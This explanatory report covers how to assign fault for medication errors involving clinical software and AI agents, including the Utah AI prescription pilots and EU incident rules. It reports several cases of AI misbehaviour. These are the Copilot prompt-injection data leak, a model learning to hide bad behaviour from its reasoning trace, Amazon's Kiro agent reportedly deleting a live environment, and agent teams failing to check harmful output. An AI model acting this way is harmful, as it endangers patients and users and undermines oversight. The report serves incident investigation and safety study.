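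Reporting rules can also distort comparisons of harm. The FDA received 266 reports about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021, 241 of them from manufacturers. Researchers who coded the reports with an extended version of Magrabi's classification attributed 248 to the device and 18 to its use. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. These figures don't establish that users' mistakes are four times as dangerous, because manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that harm nobody, while a user who makes a harmless mistake has little reason to tell anyone. One mammography device also accounted for 184 of the reports. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 36 AI devices, or 5.2% of those reviewed, had any adverse event on record with the agency.

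### Letting software do the coding

Expert coding is slow and expensive, so Wang, Lyell and colleagues developed text classifiers to find safety events involving machine learning in the FDA's database. A language model could do similar work and also suggest a cause for each incident.

Any such tool will have trouble with rare events. In the Australian reports that Magrabi and colleagues started with, 99 of 42,616 incidents involved computers. If a classifier found 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would return about 89 real cases and 425 false ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. The classifier would still be useful if somebody read the flagged reports, since 514 are much quicker to read than 42,616, but the number of flags would be a poor estimate of how often software goes wrong.

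Before relying on a model's codes, a hospital should have two people code a few hundred reports without seeing the model's answers, then compare all three sets of codes with one another. The sample should include plenty of reports from the rare categories, or the model could score well on overall agreement while missing nearly all of them. It also matters whose codes the model is trained on, because a model trained on Limmen and colleagues' codes would learn to count a wrong tick in the electronic record as a human error and could still have an excellent kappa when compared with their codes.

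## Judging the human check when software recommends or acts

When software proposes a dose and a doctor approves it, the record shows a human decision, and someone coding the incident may well attribute the error to the doctor. But a doctor who has ten seconds per order, sees only the information the software used, and cannot easily refuse provides little real check. Before blaming anyone for approving a wrong dose, an investigator needs to find out whether that person had a fair chance of catching it.

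### When an approval counts as a check

A reviewer needs enough time to check each order. If the audit log shows that a doctor approved 90 renewals in half an hour, each got 20 seconds on average. The investigator can ask a colleague to check a few of the same orders thoroughly and see how long it takes.

The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. A pharmacist who recalculates a heparin rate from the same mistyped weight will get the same wrong rate. Writing down their own answer before they see the software's also helps reviewers. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who did this.

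Some reviewers have no real authority to refuse an order. *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) reports, based on observing and interviewing prescribers, that the doctors who received alerts were often not the ones who had chosen the drug. A junior doctor entering a senior colleague's order will find it much easier to dismiss an alert than to challenge the colleague. The investigator should count how often reviewers at the hospital have refused an order in recent months. If there were no refusals in 5,000 reviews, either the software is excellent or the reviewers are not checking the orders.

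The software's error rate also matters, because few people stay alert when they rarely find a mistake. If the software makes one mistake in 1,000 orders, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will see an error about once every 20 working days, or about once a month.

A hospital can measure how well human review works by planting known errors in a test queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch six of 20, the check is worth keeping, but it would be unfair to treat each missed error as a personal failing.

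### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the software missed it (an omission error). Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017).

Each student used a simulated ordering system to prescribe for nine invented patients. Every patient's list included one clearly dangerous drug order, and the other orders were safe. For three patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous order. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous order and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

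| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous order | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but students who got wrong alerts did much worse than students who got none. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases detectably affected the bias.

The figures also suggest how much of an error to attribute to the software. If wrong alerts never helped a student who would otherwise have made the mistake, the share of mistakes that the software caused is:

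Missed a dangerous order: (77.8 − 49.1) ÷ 77.8 ≈ 37%

Left out a safe drug: (64.3 − 7.4) ÷ 64.3 ≈ 88%

Students who left out a safe drug after a false alert nearly always did so because of the alert. But when a student missed a danger that the software had also missed, the student would probably have missed it without any software.

However, the first figure depends on what the failed software is compared with. Relative to working software, the failure caused 89% of the missed dangers, calculated as (77.8 − 8.3) ÷ 77.8. This comparison is better if the hospital bought the software to catch such errors and told its doctors to expect the alerts. An investigator who says the software "contributed" to a missed error should therefore say what the doctor would have had instead.

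These percentages would be different on a real ward, because the students had little experience, no patient could come to harm, and they missed half of the dangerous orders even without alerts. But more than three quarters of the students missed an error that the software also missed, so it is hard to call a young doctor careless for doing the same. Lyell and colleagues add that attempts to reduce automation bias, including training and reminders to verify, have had little success. Some people look at the right information and still don't notice the problem, so telling clinicians to be more careful is a weak recommendation for an incident report.

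Language models may make the problem worse because they can justify a wrong answer fluently. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultations, predicted that doctors would act on such answers. It cited an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

In a later randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw unaltered advice, and the other half saw advice with errors planted in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% with the unaltered advice and about 73% with the planted errors, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate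 a model's output. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial also tested only diagnosis, and doctors might treat a suggested dose differently.

### When overriding an alert is reasonable

Investigators more often face the opposite case, in which the software warned correctly and the doctor dismissed the warning. *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses* (Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues, 2014) examined all 5,402,504 medication orders placed at a children's hospital over two years. About 8% produced a visible alert, and a quarter of those alerts concerned overdoses. Doctors and other users took corrective action after only 4% to 10% of dosing alerts, and trainees did so more often than their seniors.

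Users were even less likely to act when the overdose was larger, but some of the largest overdoses may have existed only in the software, for example because of a mismatch in units. The researchers sorted overdoses of more than 100 times the recommended dose into eight types of cause and found a design change that would address each.

Staff at other hospitals also override most alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per drug. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff also overrode about three quarters of the smart pump alerts for newborns' infusions.

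Most of these alerts were probably not worth acting on. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the clinically relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 alerts like these, of which about 73 matter. A doctor who read every alert and made no mistakes would still override the other 927, or 92.7%, while one who dismissed every alert unread would override 100%. These rates are so close that a high override rate is almost no evidence of carelessness.

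Checking also has a cost. At one minute per alert, the doctor would spend nearly 17 hours on the 1,000 alerts, or about 14 minutes for each one that mattered. That is time well spent if the alert prevents a death, but not if it prevents a second order for the same laxative. (Almost 80% of the Saudi alerts were about duplicate drugs.)

After an overdose, the investigator knows that the alert was one of the 73, but the doctor did not. To judge the doctor fairly, the investigator should ask whether anything at the time set that alert apart from the other 927. If it had the same color, size and wording as a warning about a trivial excess, the hospital should first look at the design. If it was a distinctive warning that the doctor saw twice a year and that was usually right, dismissing it is much harder to defend. The investigator should therefore count how often that doctor had seen that alert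 in recent months and how often it had been right. The doctor and pharmacist who dismissed alerts about 38½ tablets at UCSF deserve the same inquiry.

Baysari describes a case where the answer isn't obvious. A hospital meant to send a 33-year-old man with epilepsy home on 500 mg of phenytoin once a day. The ordering software defaulted to "three times daily", and the resident, who was new to the system, didn't notice. The resident overrode an alert about the high dose, and the community pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. After two days the man had trouble walking and his mother called the hospital, and he later recovered.

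The alert was right, but the resident's own note said "once daily", so the resident knew the plan and may have thought the alert was about the large single dose, which was intentional. An alert that gave the daily total as 1,500 mg instead of the intended 500 mg would have been harder to misread. The hospital changed the default to once daily, which protects future patients even if a resident ignores the alert.

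### The nearest human

The incident data do not prove that people are the weak link. In the FDA reports on machine-learning devices, which Lyell and several of the same colleagues coded, a reported use problem was about four times as likely as a device problem to have caused harm, but device problems harmed more patients in total.

Reporting rules explain some of that difference. Clinicians may also have caught many of the device faults before they reached the patient, while nobody was placed to catch the clinicians' own mistakes. If so, clinicians deserve part of the credit for the low rate of harm from device faults, but the statistics record the mistakes they made without recording the faults they caught.

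The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

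The argument is that people tend to blame the nearest human, and that such blame is unfair because the person had little control. The first claim fits the convictions in Nashville and Panama, where courts punished only people who had used the technology. The second has to be shown in each case. RaDonda Vaught, for instance, could have read the label on the vial, whatever drug the cabinet had dispensed.

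Defenders of human oversight reply that someone must be able to stop a wrong dose, and that a named person who is accountable for the dose has a reason to check it. Without such a person, a patient may face a company that blames the model and a hospital that blames the company. Even a weak check catches some errors. Students in the prescribing experiment spotted 22% of the dangerous orders even when the alerts were wrong, and without the students nobody would have spotted any.

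The reply is a good argument for keeping a human reviewer, but reviewers can fairly be blamed for the errors they miss only if they have time, separate information and the power to refuse. A hospital that gives its reviewers none of these has chosen a weak check and should answer for that choice. Blaming the reviewer would also remove the hospital's reason to improve the software.

### Who answers for an AI prescription in Utah

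Utah is testing prescription renewals with less human review. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. The pilot excludes controlled substances. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system compares the answers with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Utah waived its own rules to allow this, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

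The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the human check in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

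If the first 250 patients produced no serious error, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, so the state would learn almost nothing about any particular drug. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, a much stronger test than the one in the agreement. In Phase 3, the monthly review would miss at least nine in ten wrong renewals. The pharmacist, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor, would often be the only professional to look at it before the patient took the drug.

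In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. How much this protected patients depends on what the doctor could see. The AI office's own *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the dispensing record can leave out, including recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A doctor who reviews a renewal using only that record and the patient's answers can't supply the missing facts.

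The memorandum also points out that doctors in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. This is a fair defense of the pilot, since the alternative to software may be a tired doctor clicking through 60 requests. It is also a reason not to treat a doctor's signature as proof of safety, in the pilot or in ordinary practice. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full health records or have a free video visit.

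Evidence that doctors agree with the system needs careful interpretation. Doctronic says that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Fortune reports. According to the company's proposal to the state, that figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits, not from renewals, and the main diagnosis matched in only 81% of those visits. Agreement during Phase 1 is more relevant, but doctors who see the system's decision first may go along with it. A better test would have doctors decide a sample of requests without seeing the system's answer. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the AI office, according to the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In the analyses that Doctronic gave the office, disagreements between its system and the supervising clinicians carried a minor-to-moderate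 risk at worst.

Nobody yet knows who would pay for a serious error. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

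The agreement leaves harmed patients free to sue Doctronic. It also says that the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber for a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. This partly answers Elish's objection, because the state will not punish doctors for being named on a decision they did not make. But the promise covers only discipline by the division, so a patient might still sue the doctor. A doctor who reviews renewals in Phase 1 may not be protected after a careless review, because that doctor is more than the named prescriber.

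Doctronic's terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, because the system was in effect exercising clinical judgment. A State of Utah presentation now lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. The company says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI system.

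In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). A first prescription is harder to check than a renewal because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. The liability wording in Nolla's agreement is also narrower than in Doctronic's. Doctronic's agreement preserves the remedies of anyone "harmed", while the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) for Nolla refers to people "physically harmed" and makes an exception for the relief it grants the company.

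## Finding the cause of an AI agent's error

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software will renew most prescriptions before any doctor sees them. If it gets a dose wrong, investigators may have nobody to interview. Such software is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as databases, browsers or ordering systems. Its AI model runs within scaffolding, the code that builds the model's inputs, passes its outputs to the tools and applies checks. The cause of a wrong dose may lie in the model, the scaffolding, a tool, the patient's record, or how a clinic combined them.

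### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error to AI agents. It sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from task to task. Contextual factors are specific to the task. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, and the term does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

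| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; learning methods; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); scaffolding | The system prompt, scaffolding logs, system documents and change logs |
| Contextual factors | An unclear or conflicting task; faulty tools; missing or misleading information | The user's request, the information the agent retrieved, and each tool's version, state and errors |
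| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and action | The model's responses and actions, and its reasoning trace |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an action. An agent renewing a prescription might make an error in observation (overlooking the unit of a patient's weight), understanding (mistaking pounds for kilograms), decision-making (ordering a dose without asking about a missing unit), or action (entering the correct dose in the wrong field).

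An agent's cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but Ezell and colleagues trace that error back to system and contextual factors. An investigator who concludes that the agent misunderstood the patient's weight still has to find out why, just as they would if a nurse had misread a label.

Even a well-publicized incident is hard to explain without the right evidence. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could list likely factors of each kind from public accounts, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. These two failures may need different fixes, but telling them apart required logs that Microsoft had not published.

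### What to report and what to keep

Much of the useful evidence is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Evidence | Report by default | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of the model and of each part of the scaffolding, with times and identifiers |
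| System | The exact model and system version; links to public documents; harmless settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies | Details of training and testing; a log of changes to the model and scaffolding |
| Tools | Name and version; what the tool lets the agent do; instructions; access requirements; what user data it collects | What the agent tried to do; what the tool returned; any errors; the tool's state before, during and after |

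For serious incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the system itself, with the same model version and software environment.

Companies may delete the logs before anyone notices an error. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies kept nothing. The physicists in Panama took seven months to discover their mistake. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, and prescribing is surely one of those areas.

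### How the medication methods carry over

**Reconstructing the event from logs** can work better for an agent than for a doctor, provided the agent's log includes the exact text the model received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of 220 failed agent runs and had language models look for the faulty step. The models found it in 30% of runs when given the full record, but in only 17% when given the agents' outputs without their inputs or the system's setup.

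The reasoning trace takes the place of an interview and needs similar caution. Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace may not reflect what actually produced the action. They also cite evidence that a model can learn to hide bad behavior if its developers penalize it for reasoning about that behavior openly. A trace that includes "44 kg" is a good lead, but the investigator should still change the unit in the record and see whether the dose changes.

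Telling a fault from a use error takes two tests, because the clinic uses the agent as a device, and the agent in turn uses the ordering tool. The investigator can test the scaffolding by sending a known weight through it and checking what reaches the model. If the scaffolding drops the unit, the model never receives it. If the unit arrives intact, the investigator then checks whether the ordering tool's fields and messages made the mistake easy to make.

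Investigators can run the substitution test as an experiment by putting a different model in the same scaffolding. They can also ask clinicians to read the same record and write down a dose. If the clinicians also get the dose wrong, the record needs fixing regardless of which software reads it.

Agents differ most from people in how many times an event can be replayed with them. A nurse can replay an overdose only once or twice before remembering it, but an agent whose memory is cleared can start afresh hundreds of times. Repetition is also necessary because an agent's output varies. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one system given one task can produce substantially different runs. A single rerun without the error is therefore weak evidence.

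A hospital can keep a suspect pump for testing, but it usually can't keep a model that runs on a vendor's computers. If the vendor withdraws the version involved in the error, later reruns will test a different model. The hospital should rerun the case within a few days of the error, or have a contract that requires the vendor to keep the old version available.

### An invented case: 44 pounds read as 44 kilograms

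This example is invented. A child who weighs 44 lb (20 kg) takes a drug at 10 mg per kilogram, so each dose should be 200 mg. The clinic recorded the weight as "44" without a unit, because the staff all know that their scales show pounds. An agent renewing the prescription recalculates the dose because the child has grown. It treats the weight as 44 kg and orders 440 mg, and the ordering tool accepts the order.

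The investigator sets up the same model version, settings, instructions and record, with a test copy of the ordering tool that cannot reach a pharmacy. A run counts as a failure if the tool accepts a dose more than 10% above 200 mg. The investigator runs the agent 50 times as it was. The next 50 runs use a record that says "44 lb". For the last 50, the record again has no unit, but the tool rejects anything above 300 mg for a child of this age. (A limit per kilogram would rely on the same wrong weight.)

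| Setup | Failures | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| Unit label in the record | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| Dose limit in the tool | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |

The agent would probably repeat the original overdose in at least a quarter of renewals with this record, but an investigator who reran it only once would have a 64% chance of seeing a correct order. If all 50 runs had produced correct orders, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 7%, or the setup might have left out something that contributed to the original error.

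The label cut the failure rate by 32 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 17 to 46 points, so it clearly helps. The label and the dose limit performed too similarly to tell which works better.

These rates also give the chance that each missing safeguard made the difference, provided that neither safeguard causes failures of its own:

Missing label: (18 − 2) ÷ 18 ≈ 89%

Missing limit: (18 − 3) ÷ 18 ≈ 83%

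The two figures add up to 172%, so, like the figures for the fluorouracil overdose, they can't be used as shares of the blame. They do show that either safeguard alone would probably have protected the child.

The clinic should answer for connecting an agent to a record that only its own staff could read safely. The ordering tool accepted more than twice the correct dose. The best evidence against the model is that it failed twice even when the record labeled the unit.

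In 17 of the last 50 logged runs, the agent tried to order 440 mg and the tool rejected the order. In 14 of those runs, the agent went back to the record, worked out that the weight was in pounds and ordered 200 mg. In the other three, it ordered 300 mg, the most the tool would accept. An investigator who counted only rejected orders would have recorded the limit as successful in all 17 runs, even though the agent still ordered too much in three of them.

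To find out whether the choice of model mattered, the investigator needs another 50 runs with a comparable model. If that model also fails about 18 times, replacing the first one would not help much. If it asks for the unit every time, whoever chose the first model should be asked to explain that choice.

All of these runs used one child's record, so the intervals do not apply to the clinic's other patients. The investigator should repeat the test with other patient weights and drugs. It is also worth doing more runs, since catching an error that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 300, which is feasible with software.

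### Can software find the faulty step?

Agents can take hundreds of steps on a task, and reading their logs is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on questions that required research. Its dataset, Who&When, marks the "decisive error" in each run, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling these errors and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, language models named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the exact step in 14.2%.

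Results have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to map how each step drew on earlier ones, then trace errors through the map. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps in a log by how likely each was to be decisive. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) worked back from the final answer through the handoffs between agents.

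| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 natural failures (Who&When) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 with planted errors | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural failures | – | 27.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,140 long runs, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

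Planted errors are much easier to find than the natural ones a hospital will face. Duan and colleagues' program found nine in ten planted errors but only about a quarter of natural ones. Using a newer model does not remove the difficulty. Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step at fault in 46.2% of the Who&When runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, about the same as with two cheaper models. The step is also harder to find in long logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models by asking them directly for the step, and the best scores were 52% on short logs and 39% on long ones.

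Finding the cause is difficult partly because researchers disagree about which step should count as the cause. Suppose one agent reads pounds as kilograms and a second agent that checks doses misses the error. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is the misreading, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would choose the missed check, because the run could still have been saved until then. Neither rule is wrong, but a hospital that buys an attribution tool should know which one it uses, because the choice affects which agent is blamed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several failure-inducing steps in one run, which fits medication errors better.

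It also matters whether an agent introduced an error or only passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Quincy and Honolulu, and the final answer repeated the mistake. When Guo and colleagues had a model check how each agent used what it received, the model's accuracy in finding the exact step where the error occurred rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Results were mixed when the model was told only which steps were connected.

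For now, these tools are most useful for narrowing the search. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labeled error in 72% of the Who&When runs, so an investigator could start near the step it picks, correct each suspect step in turn, and rerun the agent from that point. Chen and colleagues tried an automated version of this, which raised the share of errors traced to the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

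### When each agent does only its own part

A search for the faulty agent can also fail because every agent did what it was told. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight others. The researchers ran most setups about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

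With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so the gap did not always grow with the model's ability.

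The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher than a team's. Adjusting for those three behaviors cut the difference to 4 points, so they statistically accounted for 84% of it. The link was much weaker in the news task.

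A language model assessed these behaviors with access to the logs and the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence for every finding, but outcome bias might affect a model too. The experiments with different team structures don't depend on those assessments. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first, brought the teams back to the single agent's level. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

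If a team of prescribing agents orders a wrong dose, the investigator should ask which agent was assigned to check the final order against the patient. If none was, the main fault lies with whoever divided up the work.

### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The following February the Financial Times reported, citing four unnamed people, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and that nobody had to review their changes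 first.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and the wide permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had made a smaller change. Both were therefore but-for causes of the outage, and the label "user error" covers only one of them.

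The substitution test is whether a competent engineer with the same permissions would have been likely to delete the environment. Amazon applied a weaker form of it by arguing that a person could have done the same, which is true of almost any engineer with those permissions. Gizmodo similarly pointed out that a person could have made this error but an AI agent did. Amazon is right, however, that an agent's involvement doesn't prove that the agent made the outage more likely.

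Outsiders cannot determine what caused the outage because AWS never made its internal report public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon investigated the outage itself, and it has an interest in the answer because it built and sells the agent, Kiro, employed the engineers and set the permissions. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot check what they saw.

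The dispute resumed in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's online store. According to CNBC's reporting, as described by Fortune (2026), internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the company's systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or hidden a cause, and an outsider can't tell which without the incident records.

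For the December outage, the activity log would show what the engineers asked Kiro to do, what it proposed, and whether anyone approved the deletion. The access records would show who set the permissions and whether they were broader than Amazon's rules allowed. An engineer who read "delete the environment" and approved it made a very different mistake from one who asked for a small fix and never saw the plan.

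Amazon could then give the same version of Kiro the same task 50 times in a copy of the environment, and give 30 engineers the same task and permissions. If the agent deleted the environment in 20 runs and none of the engineers did, the agent's choice would be a large part of the explanation, however badly someone had set the permissions. If the engineers deleted it about as often as the agent, Amazon's account would be much stronger.

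## Writing the incident report on an AI agent

Amazon could attribute its Cost Explorer outage to "user error" and keep its internal report private, but a company whose agent gives a patient the wrong dose may have to tell a regulator. Most laws on AI incidents, however, were written for other kinds of harm. The person filling in the form also has to enter a cause, often before anyone has investigated.

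An invented incident shows how the rules work. A hospital's rheumatology clinic uses an AI agent to prepare repeat prescriptions, which a doctor approves. One patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The agent enters the dose but leaves the frequency at the ordering tool's default, "daily". The doctor approves the order and a pharmacy dispenses it. After six days the patient has taken 90 mg instead of 15 mg and goes into hospital with mouth ulcers and a dangerously low white blood cell count. The patient recovers. Two weeks earlier, a pharmacist had caught the same mistake in another patient's renewal and phoned the clinic. The clinic corrected that one order, but nobody reported the near miss.

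The mistake is familiar. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices has long advised hospitals to make "weekly" the default for oral methotrexate and to block daily orders unless the doctor confirms a suitable reason, such as cancer.

### Which rules would require a report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company behind it) to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an official copy of the current text, the provider must report as soon as it finds that the system caused the harm or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. The first report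 may be incomplete.

In effect, nobody has to file an incident report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and in July the EU postponed the rules that define them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those rules start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Medical devices belong to the second group, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

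Even after 2028, the methotrexate overdose would probably not need a report under Article 73. For AI systems that are medical devices, the article covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Manufacturers report physical harm to device regulators under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. They have 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. They must also report events that might have led to such harm, so the near miss would count too.

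Under a separate rule in the AI Act, makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission published a form for this on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The duty took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

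This rule might cover the overdose if the agent ran on such a model, but the model's maker may never hear of a mistake at one clinic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found an explicit reporting channel in only six.

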